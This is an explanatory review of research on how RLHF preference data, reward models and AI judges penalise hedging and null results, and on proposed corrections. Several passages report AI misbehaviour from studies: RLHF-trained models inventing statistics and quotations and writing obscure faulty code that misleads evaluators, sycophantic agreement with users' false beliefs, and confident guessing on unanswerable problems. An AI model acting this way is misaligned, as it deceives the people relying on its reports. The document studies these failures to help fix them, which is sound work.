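| Community Alignment, conversations about values in five countries | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) | 12% |

PRISM's raters voted against both definitive opinions and answers that expressed only uncertainty. On subjects such as abortion and religion, they seem to have wanted a substantive reply that didn't take sides, which is different from wanting an honest account of weak evidence. The phrase "it depends" had no detectable effect on preferences in Community Alignment, perhaps because an answer that explains what it depends on is still useful.

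The feature behind the HH-RLHF result, which looks like the clearest evidence of a penalty, combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with different embeddings, one feature described responses that deflect a question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected the data, print similar replies from their trained assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, the assistant answered that it didn't understand the question. A rater could vote against that reply without objecting to honest uncertainty.

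PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gives a hint of how hedging affects preferences when it is separated from refusal. Definitive answers had a win rate 9 points higher than answers that hedged or refused. But a separate feature for tentative wording, which didn't mention refusal, was associated with a win rate 3 points higher, though this difference is probably not significant.

Movva and colleagues note that the features they identify may not cause raters' choices. This matters less for training, because a reward model can learn to penalise uncertainty that merely accompanies bad answers. They see this risk in HH-RLHF, where a model might learn to avoid all uncertainty when raters only wanted helpful answers.

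The removal of questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, is a more serious limitation for null results. Correctness might be the main factor in choosing between responses to those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The doctor's question about the 400-patient trial would probably have been removed too. The main analysis also uses embeddings of the responses alone, so an "I don't know" has much the same embedding whether or not the answer was available.

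*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena using a different method. It used an AI model to decide which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those decisions with about 10,000 human votes. Per 100 comparisons, the more confident response won about 10 more times than it lost, and the response that admitted more limitations or uncertainty lost about 5 more times than it won. These figures don't adjust for length, and the AI model tended to judge the same responses both more confident and more factually correct.

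Confidence is also hard to label consistently. When two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand, they agreed on which response was more confident in only 67% of the cases where both saw a difference. AI models can disagree even more. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o, a Gemini model rated GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident, while a Claude model rated it as much more confident.

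In some datasets, the preferred responses contain more hedging. One is VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V rated answers to questions about images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in pairs of similar length, the preferred responses had 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The share of responses with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% for preferred responses and 55.5% for rejected ones. A developer who mixes VLFeedback with HH-RLHF would train a reward model on opposing signals about uncertainty.

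### Why a dataset can be silent on null results

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if it concerns a quality that differs between the paired responses, because raters can't express a preference about something both responses share. It is expressed if that quality predicts which response the raters chose.

Suppose two responses to the doctor both correctly report that the new dose made no detectable difference, but only one uses bullet points. The rater's choice may show a preference about bullet points, but not about null results. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so whatever the null finding adds to both cancels out. Measuring a penalty on null results requires pairs in which one response correctly reports the null result and the other claims a benefit that the data don't support.

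Preference datasets probably contain few pairs in which one response reports no effect and the other reports an effect. Few people paste trial data into a chatbot to produce preference data, and two responses to the same data will often agree. Movva and colleagues list 160 features across their seven datasets, and none describes a report that a test found no effect. The datasets could still contain such pairs, because 32 features per dataset are too few to capture many rare contrasts.

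How developers generate responses also determines what raters can express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and they often differ in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, so its responses differ more in their content. A dataset built like PRISM may contain many evasions but no well-supported null reports to compare them with.

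A reward model trained on preference data might apply what it learned from evasive answers to reports of null results. Something similar could happen with sustainability. In Community Alignment, mentioning it lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. Someone who asked for formal outfits, for instance, got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could also penalize mentioning sustainability in answers to questions where it matters.

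Developers can look for this gap before they pay any raters, because the first two steps of the method need only the responses. If no feature separates sound null reports from unsupported positive ones, developers can write pairs that contrast the two.

Changing the labels on existing pairs would be cheaper. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where voters often preferred a harmful response to a refusal. They reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, and a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% with no detectable loss elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping labels might also reduce overconfidence, but warn that it could introduce new biases. In HH-RLHF, for example, reversing the labels on "expresses uncertainty or deflects" would reward deflection as well as expressed uncertainty.

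### What raters are told, and what happens to close calls

Published instructions differ on whether a rater should reward accuracy or personal satisfaction. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. Otherwise they largely let the workers rely on their own intuitions, and they didn't expect much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken links, which they could have caught with a single click. Their choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

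*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reproduces Community Alignment's instructions to rank responses by "personal preferences, values, and interests". These instructions suit a study of how values differ between people. But they have the same drawback as asking how happy a user would be with a response, because a disappointed rater can rank an accurate null report low.

The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) are more demanding. Raters score each response on five scales, justify their scores in writing and may use a search engine to check facts. Having to give reasons might make raters more careful about rejecting a sound null report, but they can't use a search engine to check whether someone analysed a private data file correctly.

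AI judges can receive more explicit criteria. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, which distinguishes vague doubt from doubt about a specific point. A judge using this prompt could score a well-founded null report fairly, but only if it can determine that the null result is correct.

How developers treat close calls can change the size of a penalty. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the rater chose the weakest available strength of preference, and weighted the rest equally. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes keeping close calls. Its raters had to call one response "slightly better" when the difference was marginal, which happened in about 18% of choices, and the developers counted those as ordinary preferences.

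Suppose 100 raters compare a sound null report with a bolder one. Forty have a clear preference, and 24 of those prefer the bolder report. The other 60 see almost no difference. If the close calls are discarded, the bolder report wins 60% of the time, so its reward should be about 0.41 higher. If the other 60 raters' votes are included and split evenly, it wins 54% of the time and the reward gap shrinks to 0.16. But if the bolder report's style sways those raters 36 to 24 in its favor, it wins 60% again, and the developers can't tell how many of those votes reflect a real opinion.

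Movva and colleagues' own figures depend on similar decisions. They left ties out of the regression. For PRISM, where people ranked up to four responses, they compared only the best response with the worst. An effect on closer comparisons would not appear in their figures.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty, and recording how often they do. These records would be especially useful when raters compare a null report with an unsupported positive one. If raters often answered "cannot judge", developers would have reason to think that they need better ways to check the data. If raters rarely did so and still chose the positive report, it would be more plausible that they dislike null results, although some may be wrong about what they can judge.

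## How reward models and AI judges score uncertainty

Preference datasets probably contain few null reports, so a reward model must score them by extrapolating from other answers, including hedged ones. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised hedges far more heavily than the human choices in its training data did. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a penalty on hedging in all five reward models they tested, including the one that at the time led RewardBench2, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the better response.

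Three of the five models are from the Skywork series, and one is from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, which also made the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### An ideal order for four answers

Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers from four datasets covering maths, general reasoning and factual knowledge. They wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Doing this for right and wrong answers gives four responses, which a reward model that is capable of the task should score in this order:

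r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer, but never below the score of a wrong one. It should raise the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the reader that the answer may be wrong.

The sizes of these two effects determine when hedging raises a model's average reward. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward for a correct answer by c points and raises the reward for a wrong answer by b points. A model that is right with probability q then gains from hedging when q is below b / (b + c). This threshold is 50% if b and c are equal, and 75% if b is three times c. But if hedging a wrong answer leaves its reward unchanged or lowers it, the model never gains from hedging, however unsure it is.

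Overall, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it preferred the hedged version 63% of the time.

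The penalty was often large enough to outweigh correctness. When Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer but not the wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The smallest Skywork model lost 30.6 points. The OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4, but it had picked the correct answer only about half the time to begin with. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the direct wrong answer beat the hedged correct one more often than not.

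On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored a correct answer lower when it was hedged than when it was stated directly. This held even when the model could not tell the correct answer from a wrong one with neither hedged.

Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, of a kind that people also dislike. Gaertig and Simmons found that people rated an adviser lower for saying "I am not sure, but" but not for stating a range. Fein and colleagues didn't test ranges, so their results don't show how a reward model would score "The difference was 0.4 mmHg, and the data fit anything from −1.7 to +2.5".

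### Removing the direction that encodes a hedge

Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts a question and response into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, which its final layer turns into a score. The researchers ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through each model and averaged the hidden states of each group. They subtracted the direct average from the hedged average and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction p that points from direct answers towards hedged ones. They usually found p using 500 questions from a dataset and tested the correction on other questions.

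For any new response with hidden state h, the product p·h measures how far h lies along that direction. The correction subtracts this part:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the whole component. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the first measured hedging. A direct answer gives (0, 2) and its hedged version gives (1, 2). If the final layer subtracts three times the first number from the second, the direct answer scores 2 and the hedged answer scores −1. With p = (1, 0) and α = 1, the correction sets the first number to 0, and both answers score 2. Real hidden states have far more numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them.

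The table compares the models before and after the correction, averaging the four datasets equally.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% |
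| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% |

After the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.8 points. The remaining preferences also made more sense. On MMLU, a set of academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer about 99% of the time. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time on questions where it ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 34% of the time where it ranked them wrongly. The correction removes only the average effect of a hedge, so effects that vary by question can remain, and some of these seem to be related to how well the model can judge the answer. The pattern didn't hold everywhere, since Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version 61% of the time on maths questions that it got wrong.

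The correction reduced accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly. Accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less for four models and fell from 26.4% to 24.2% for the OpenAssistant model. In 257 cases, the correction changed which response a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, giving them an average of 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the responses they replaced. The correction therefore affects ordinary responses as well as the test sentence, but these ratings don't measure whether the extra uncertainty was warranted.

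It can also shrink the whole range of scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2. If β stayed the same, the KL penalty would then have about four times as much weight relative to the reward. GRPO would largely undo the rescaling in its advantages, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

A stronger correction can weaken the link between a reward model's preferred confidence label and correctness. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each model's preferred answer and noted which label the model scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They repeated the measurement after removing the directions associated with the labels, at several strengths.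 Full removal raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it at 0.35. In that model, full removal also took out some useful information about correctness. A developer would therefore have to tune α on questions with known answers, which are scarce for null results.

### Biases that are harder to remove

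The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a line to each question in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they had got right without the suggestion. Projecting out the direction for agreement reduced some of these errors but also removed useful deference. On one dataset, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred wrong suggestions 16% of the time, down from 37%. But on questions it had got wrong, it preferred a correct suggestion only 17% of the time, down from 57%.

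This is a problem for null reports because people often run a test hoping for a positive result. If the doctor writes "I think the new dose works better", a report that the dose doesn't work better may lose reward for disagreeing, even if the report contains no hedge, so removing the hedging direction wouldn't necessarily help. Chopra and colleagues saw something similar in economists, who considered a null result less publishable when experts had predicted a large effect.

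A good null report needs room to explain what the test could have detected, but newer reward models can penalise long answers because their developers tried to stop them from favouring length. When Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct maths solutions from about 170 words to about 480, the AllenAI reward model's accuracy at preferring them to wrong solutions fell from 81% to 56%. Projecting out a direction for length raised it to 76%. The added words were mostly padding, though, so they deserved less credit than a confidence interval would.

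*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure to others. It also notes that models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more. A penalty meant to reduce padding could therefore lower the scores of answers that express honest uncertainty. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues think a single direction can't correct this.

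Developers sometimes penalise hedges deliberately, because a policy can avoid being marked wrong by hedging every claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) multiplies an image caption's reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length.

### The same answer with different confidence scores

Fein and colleagues built on work by Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), who had shown in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour stated confidence for its own sake. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the first version of RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. A prompt explained the scale.

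Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical responses that differed only in their confidence scores. The models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the chosen response had a low confidence score and the rejected response had a high one, the models picked the rejected response much more often than they had without the scores.

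Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both responses. It minimises

−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and the second trains it to do the reverse on rejected ones. The method doesn't require an answer key, so it takes little work to apply to existing preference data.

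However, the lack of an answer key is a weakness for null results, because PPO-M uses raters' choices as a proxy for correctness. If raters rejected a correct null report in favour of a report that claimed an unsupported benefit, PPO-M would train the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence in the false claim and low confidence in the null result.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement from a response and scores what remains, giving r̂. It then compares r̂ with Δ, a running average of recent scores, and sets the reward to

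r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Leng and colleagues set w to 2. With that value the formula simplifies to

r − Δ = 2s(r̂ − Δ)

Stated confidence therefore scales how far a response scores above or below average. Full confidence doubles the distance, 50% confidence leaves it unchanged, and zero confidence reduces it to zero. If a report scores 1 point below average before this scaling, stating 90% confidence puts it 1.8 points below, while stating 10% puts it 0.2 points below.

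PPO-C also depends on the reward model scoring good answers highly. If the model scores a sound null report below average, the policy gets more reward for expressing doubt about a finding that the data support well. Because the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, the policy does best by stating either 0 or 1, a problem that proper scoring rules avoid.

Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on two language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, across six datasets. They measured calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first:

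| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 0.222 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% |

The third row helps show where the overconfidence came from. When training included requests for confidence but kept the original reward model, calibration was worse than with ordinary PPO. Replacing that reward model with the corrected one nearly halved the calibration error. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model's bias towards confidence can carry over to the policy.

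The effect of ordinary PPO is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration, but for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with the model before RLHF. Accuracy also usually rose, which can reduce the error even if the model's confidence stays the same.

Llama3-8B remained highly confident after either correction on grade-school maths without written reasoning, even though it got only 10% to 12% of answers right. Its calibration error was 0.88 after ordinary PPO, 0.84 after PPO-M and 0.80 after PPO-C. The corrections did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the model got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

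### AI judges that can see the right answer

An AI judge can work from written instructions and a reference answer, so one might expect it to ignore hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. For the benchmark, GPT-4o inserted common expressions of certainty or uncertainty into answers, using the phrases that Zhou and colleagues had found most often in language model output. People then checked the results and corrected unnatural wording.

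EMBER has two tasks. In the first, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. In the second, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge was right. The results for the first task use GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | Accepts a correct answer, plain | Accepts a correct answer, hedged | Picks the correct response, both plain | Picks the correct response, only that one hedged |
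|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4-turbo was a partial exception, since it accepted slightly more of these correct answers when they were hedged. In the comparison task, every judge did worse when only the correct response was hedged. Expressions of certainty also lowered scores in most cases, but usually by less than hedging did. Larger models were generally less sensitive to both kinds of wording, although GPT-4o did badly on the first task.

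GPT-4o's 19-point drop is surprising because its prompt included the reference answer, so an inability to check the answer can't explain it. A strict reading of the task might explain part of the drop, since some inserted phrases almost withdraw the answer. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a name. A judge might reasonably question whether that counts as an answer, although the instruction was to assess correctness.

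Hedges also made most judges reject more wrong answers. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers and 87% of the hedged ones. But it also rejected over half of the hedged correct answers, so the hedges mainly made it stricter rather than better at spotting errors.

Human judges did the first task on a sample of 100 questions. Three people judged the plain versions, three the emphatic versions and three the hedged versions, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. With so few questions, the test could have missed a real penalty of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

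This result supports the idea that people often penalise hedges because they can't check the answer. Once they had a reference answer, the hedge made almost no difference. But they were judging only correctness, and might still have preferred the direct version if asked which response was better.

In a final EMBER experiment, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses lowered that to 22.8%, a drop of about 1.6 points of reward in Bradley-Terry terms. By comparison, the feature for uncertainty or deflection that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF lowered reward by only about 0.28 points. The two figures come from different kinds of text, but they suggest that replacing human raters with an AI judge could make a penalty on hedging several times larger.

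In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in longer answers. They answered 100 job interview questions in both a hedged and a confident style, keeping the content the same. The hedges included "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems", which people often use out of politeness. Seven language models then scored simulated ten-question interviews on a five-point rubric.

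Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident answers 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about a fifth. (The paper reports 25.6%, roughly the gap as a share of the hedged score.) Every model scored hedged answers lower. Hedging candidates were also less likely to advance without reservations. The researchers tried three ways of reducing the bias, with uneven results across the models.

The models' explanations for their decisions could mislead a developer. In the interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues examined, the models criticised a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged cases and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the hedged and confident answers contained the same information. The difference could be due to chance. Still, a developer who read only the explanations would think the hedged candidates had given too little detail, and would have little reason to suspect that their wording had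 affected the decisions.

Most of these judges are now old, but newer work found the same kind of bias in a setting closer to null results. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less authoritative while preserving their scientific content. AI reviewers substantially preferred the high-confidence versions, and the change in wording often changed whether they accepted or rejected a paper.

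### The missing test of null results

All of these experiments change how confident a text sounds, and the reward model and EMBER tests mostly add a hedge or confidence score to a short answer. But a null result doesn't need a hedge, as in "The trial found no useful difference, and it was large enough to find one." A reward model that penalizes hedges might therefore score this sentence well, or it might score it badly if it has learned to associate "no" and "not" with refusals. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

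They carry over somewhat better to reports of ambiguous results, which have to express uncertainty. But every question in the reward model tests had a known answer, and Fein and colleagues' ideal order depends on that. For the 20-patient trial, "These data cannot settle it" is the correct answer, not a hedged version of one.

No published test appears to compare how a reward model scores a sound null report and an unsupported positive report on the same data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) gives one reason to suspect that AI judges might do badly on such a test. More than 85% of published results are positive, so a model trained on the scientific literature may be poor at recognizing failure. The paper proposes testing whether exposure to failed studies would help AI reviewers detect errors, but nobody had done so when it appeared.

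A direct test could use two versions of the 400-patient trial, with the data from one version in each prompt. In one, the new dose lowers blood pressure by 0.4 mmHg more than the standard dose, and in the other by 8 mmHg more. The researchers would write two reports of the same length and tone, one concluding that the new dose has no useful advantage and the other concluding that it has one. Each report would state only its conclusion, so that both could be scored with either dataset.

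Let d₀ be the positive report's lead over the null report when the data show no useful difference, and d₁ its lead when they show a large one. Then

bias towards positive reports = (d₀ + d₁) / 2

sensitivity to the evidence = (d₁ − d₀) / 2

Each report is correct for one dataset and wrong for the other, so a reward model that scores reports only on the evidence should have a bias close to zero. If d₀ is 0.2 and d₁ is 1.4, the bias is 0.8 and the sensitivity is 0.6. This model responds to the data, but not enough to overcome its bias, so it still scores the false positive report above the correct null one. A test that used only the first dataset would detect this error but wouldn't show whether the model had ignored the data or had a strong preference for positive findings.

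The 20-patient trial would need a third report stating that the data can't settle the question. A reward model should score that report above the other two on the small trial and below the correct one on each large trial. This would also test whether the model can distinguish a precise null result from an imprecise one, which Chopra and colleagues' experiment on economists couldn't test.

Researchers could repeat the test with the data removed from the prompt. If the scores barely changed, the reward model wasn't using the data, and correcting its bias wouldn't make it recognise a sound null result. In another version, the doctor could say that the new dose probably works, to measure how much the null report's reward falls when it contradicts the doctor. The test would need many trials and wordings, because a reward model's scores might depend on one particular phrase.

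An AI judge should also be tested with different instructions. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), a language model overlooked a false inference in a short paper when given a general prompt, but identified it when asked about the sentence that contained it. Newer judges may not need such specific prompts, but asking a judge whether the trial was large enough to detect a useful difference would show whether it could assess the null report but hadn't done so.

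## What reinforcement learning does to admissions of failure

A reward model that scores null reports slightly too low can change a policy a great deal. How much it does so depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best trades reward against that penalty:

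new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another does not improve the objective, so reward − β × ln(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every response. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(difference in reward / β).

### From a modest preference to a near-total one

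Suppose raters prefer a decisive answer to an honest null report 64% of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.575. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the decisive answer by exp(5.75), or about 315. A model that began by writing each kind of answer half the time would end up writing the null report about 0.3% of the time.

Optimisation raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Odds of 0.64 to 0.36 are 1.78 to 1, so when β is 0.1 they become about 315 to 1. The table shows how many null reports remain after training from an even split.

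| Raters who prefer the decisive answer | Null reports at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 64% | 36% | 24% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that all decisive answers share one score and all null reports another, and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs usually stop sooner, and many developers rescale rewards, which changes what a β of 0.1 means. The result also depends on the starting point. A model that wrote the null report 99.9% of the time before training would still write it 76% of the time afterwards.

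Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no KL penalty, training pushes the policy toward always giving a response that 51% of raters prefer, even if the reward model is perfect. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't change what the policy is being trained toward. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the policy's proportions match the raters'. In their experiments, this cut the mismatch by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

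Matching the raters' preferences makes sense for a choice between tea and coffee. It doesn't help much with the doctor's 400-patient trial, which didn't show a benefit, because a policy that claims one 64% of the time is wrong 64% of the time.

Comparing average scores can also mislead a developer about whether training will make a behaviour more or less common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimal training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's responses, it is positively correlated with exp(reward / β). Under weak optimisation, the behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't, but under stronger optimisation a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

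For example, suppose every null report scores 1, while 95% of bold reports score 0 and 5% score 3. Null reports then average 1 and bold reports average 0.15. If the two kinds start out equally common, the share of null reports rises to 58% when β is 1 but falls to 26% when β is 0.5. A developer testing a reward model on null reports should therefore check the highest scores it gives unsupported claims, as well as the average scores.

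The same problem arises without further training when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If bold reports always score slightly higher than null reports and the model writes each kind half the time, the developer keeps a null report only when all the samples are null reports. With eight samples, that happens about once in 256 questions, however small the gap in scores.

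Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs and found that rewards often favoured it. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreement to stop it becoming more common than it was before training. A similar correction might protect null reports, but it would need a way to recognise bold claims that the data don't support.

### When neither the model nor the judge has the evidence

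The arithmetic treats the two kinds of report as fixed, but training can change how convincing they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tried to measure this. In the question-answering task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

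After RLHF, evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model made up more believable statistics and quotations, and its faulty programs were harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying any less hard.

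Later work casts serious doubt on whether these figures describe ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that it cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. In their rerun, the policy learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

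Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show how often evaluators would have accepted the corrected model's mistakes. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. But those judges had other help that this reward model lacked.

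The flawed version still illustrates one way to train a model out of reporting ambiguous results. The passage didn't settle most of the questions, and an honest answer would have said so. But the task allowed only A or B, with an argument, and the reward model couldn't check the choice or the argument. A developer training an assistant on trial reports could easily repeat the mistake by cutting off a long data file or scoring the report without the file.

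### Refusals of unanswerable problems

Replacing the reward model with an answer checker doesn't remove the pressure to guess. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every problem in ordinary training had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0.

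Song and colleagues then tested the models on unanswerable questions, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On human-labelled word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, 11 of the 12 refusal rates were below 10% after training.

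In one example, a model with ordinary training made an assumption instead of refusing to answer. The original problem gave the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 after someone erased one of them, and asked which one was missing. The altered version left out the starting number. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. An assistant that assumed a value for missing patients would make the same kind of mistake.

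Song and colleagues addressed this by making refusal the right answer to some training problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems, for example by deleting a fact, making one vague or introducing a contradiction. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with these versions and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to them. The table shows how often each model refused after ordinary training and after training with the altered problems.

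| Model | Altered maths problems | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable maths problems usually fell by 5 points or less for all four models, but it fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems. Accuracy fell further when half the training problems were unanswerable, with Qwen2.5-7B's average going from about 55% to 45%.

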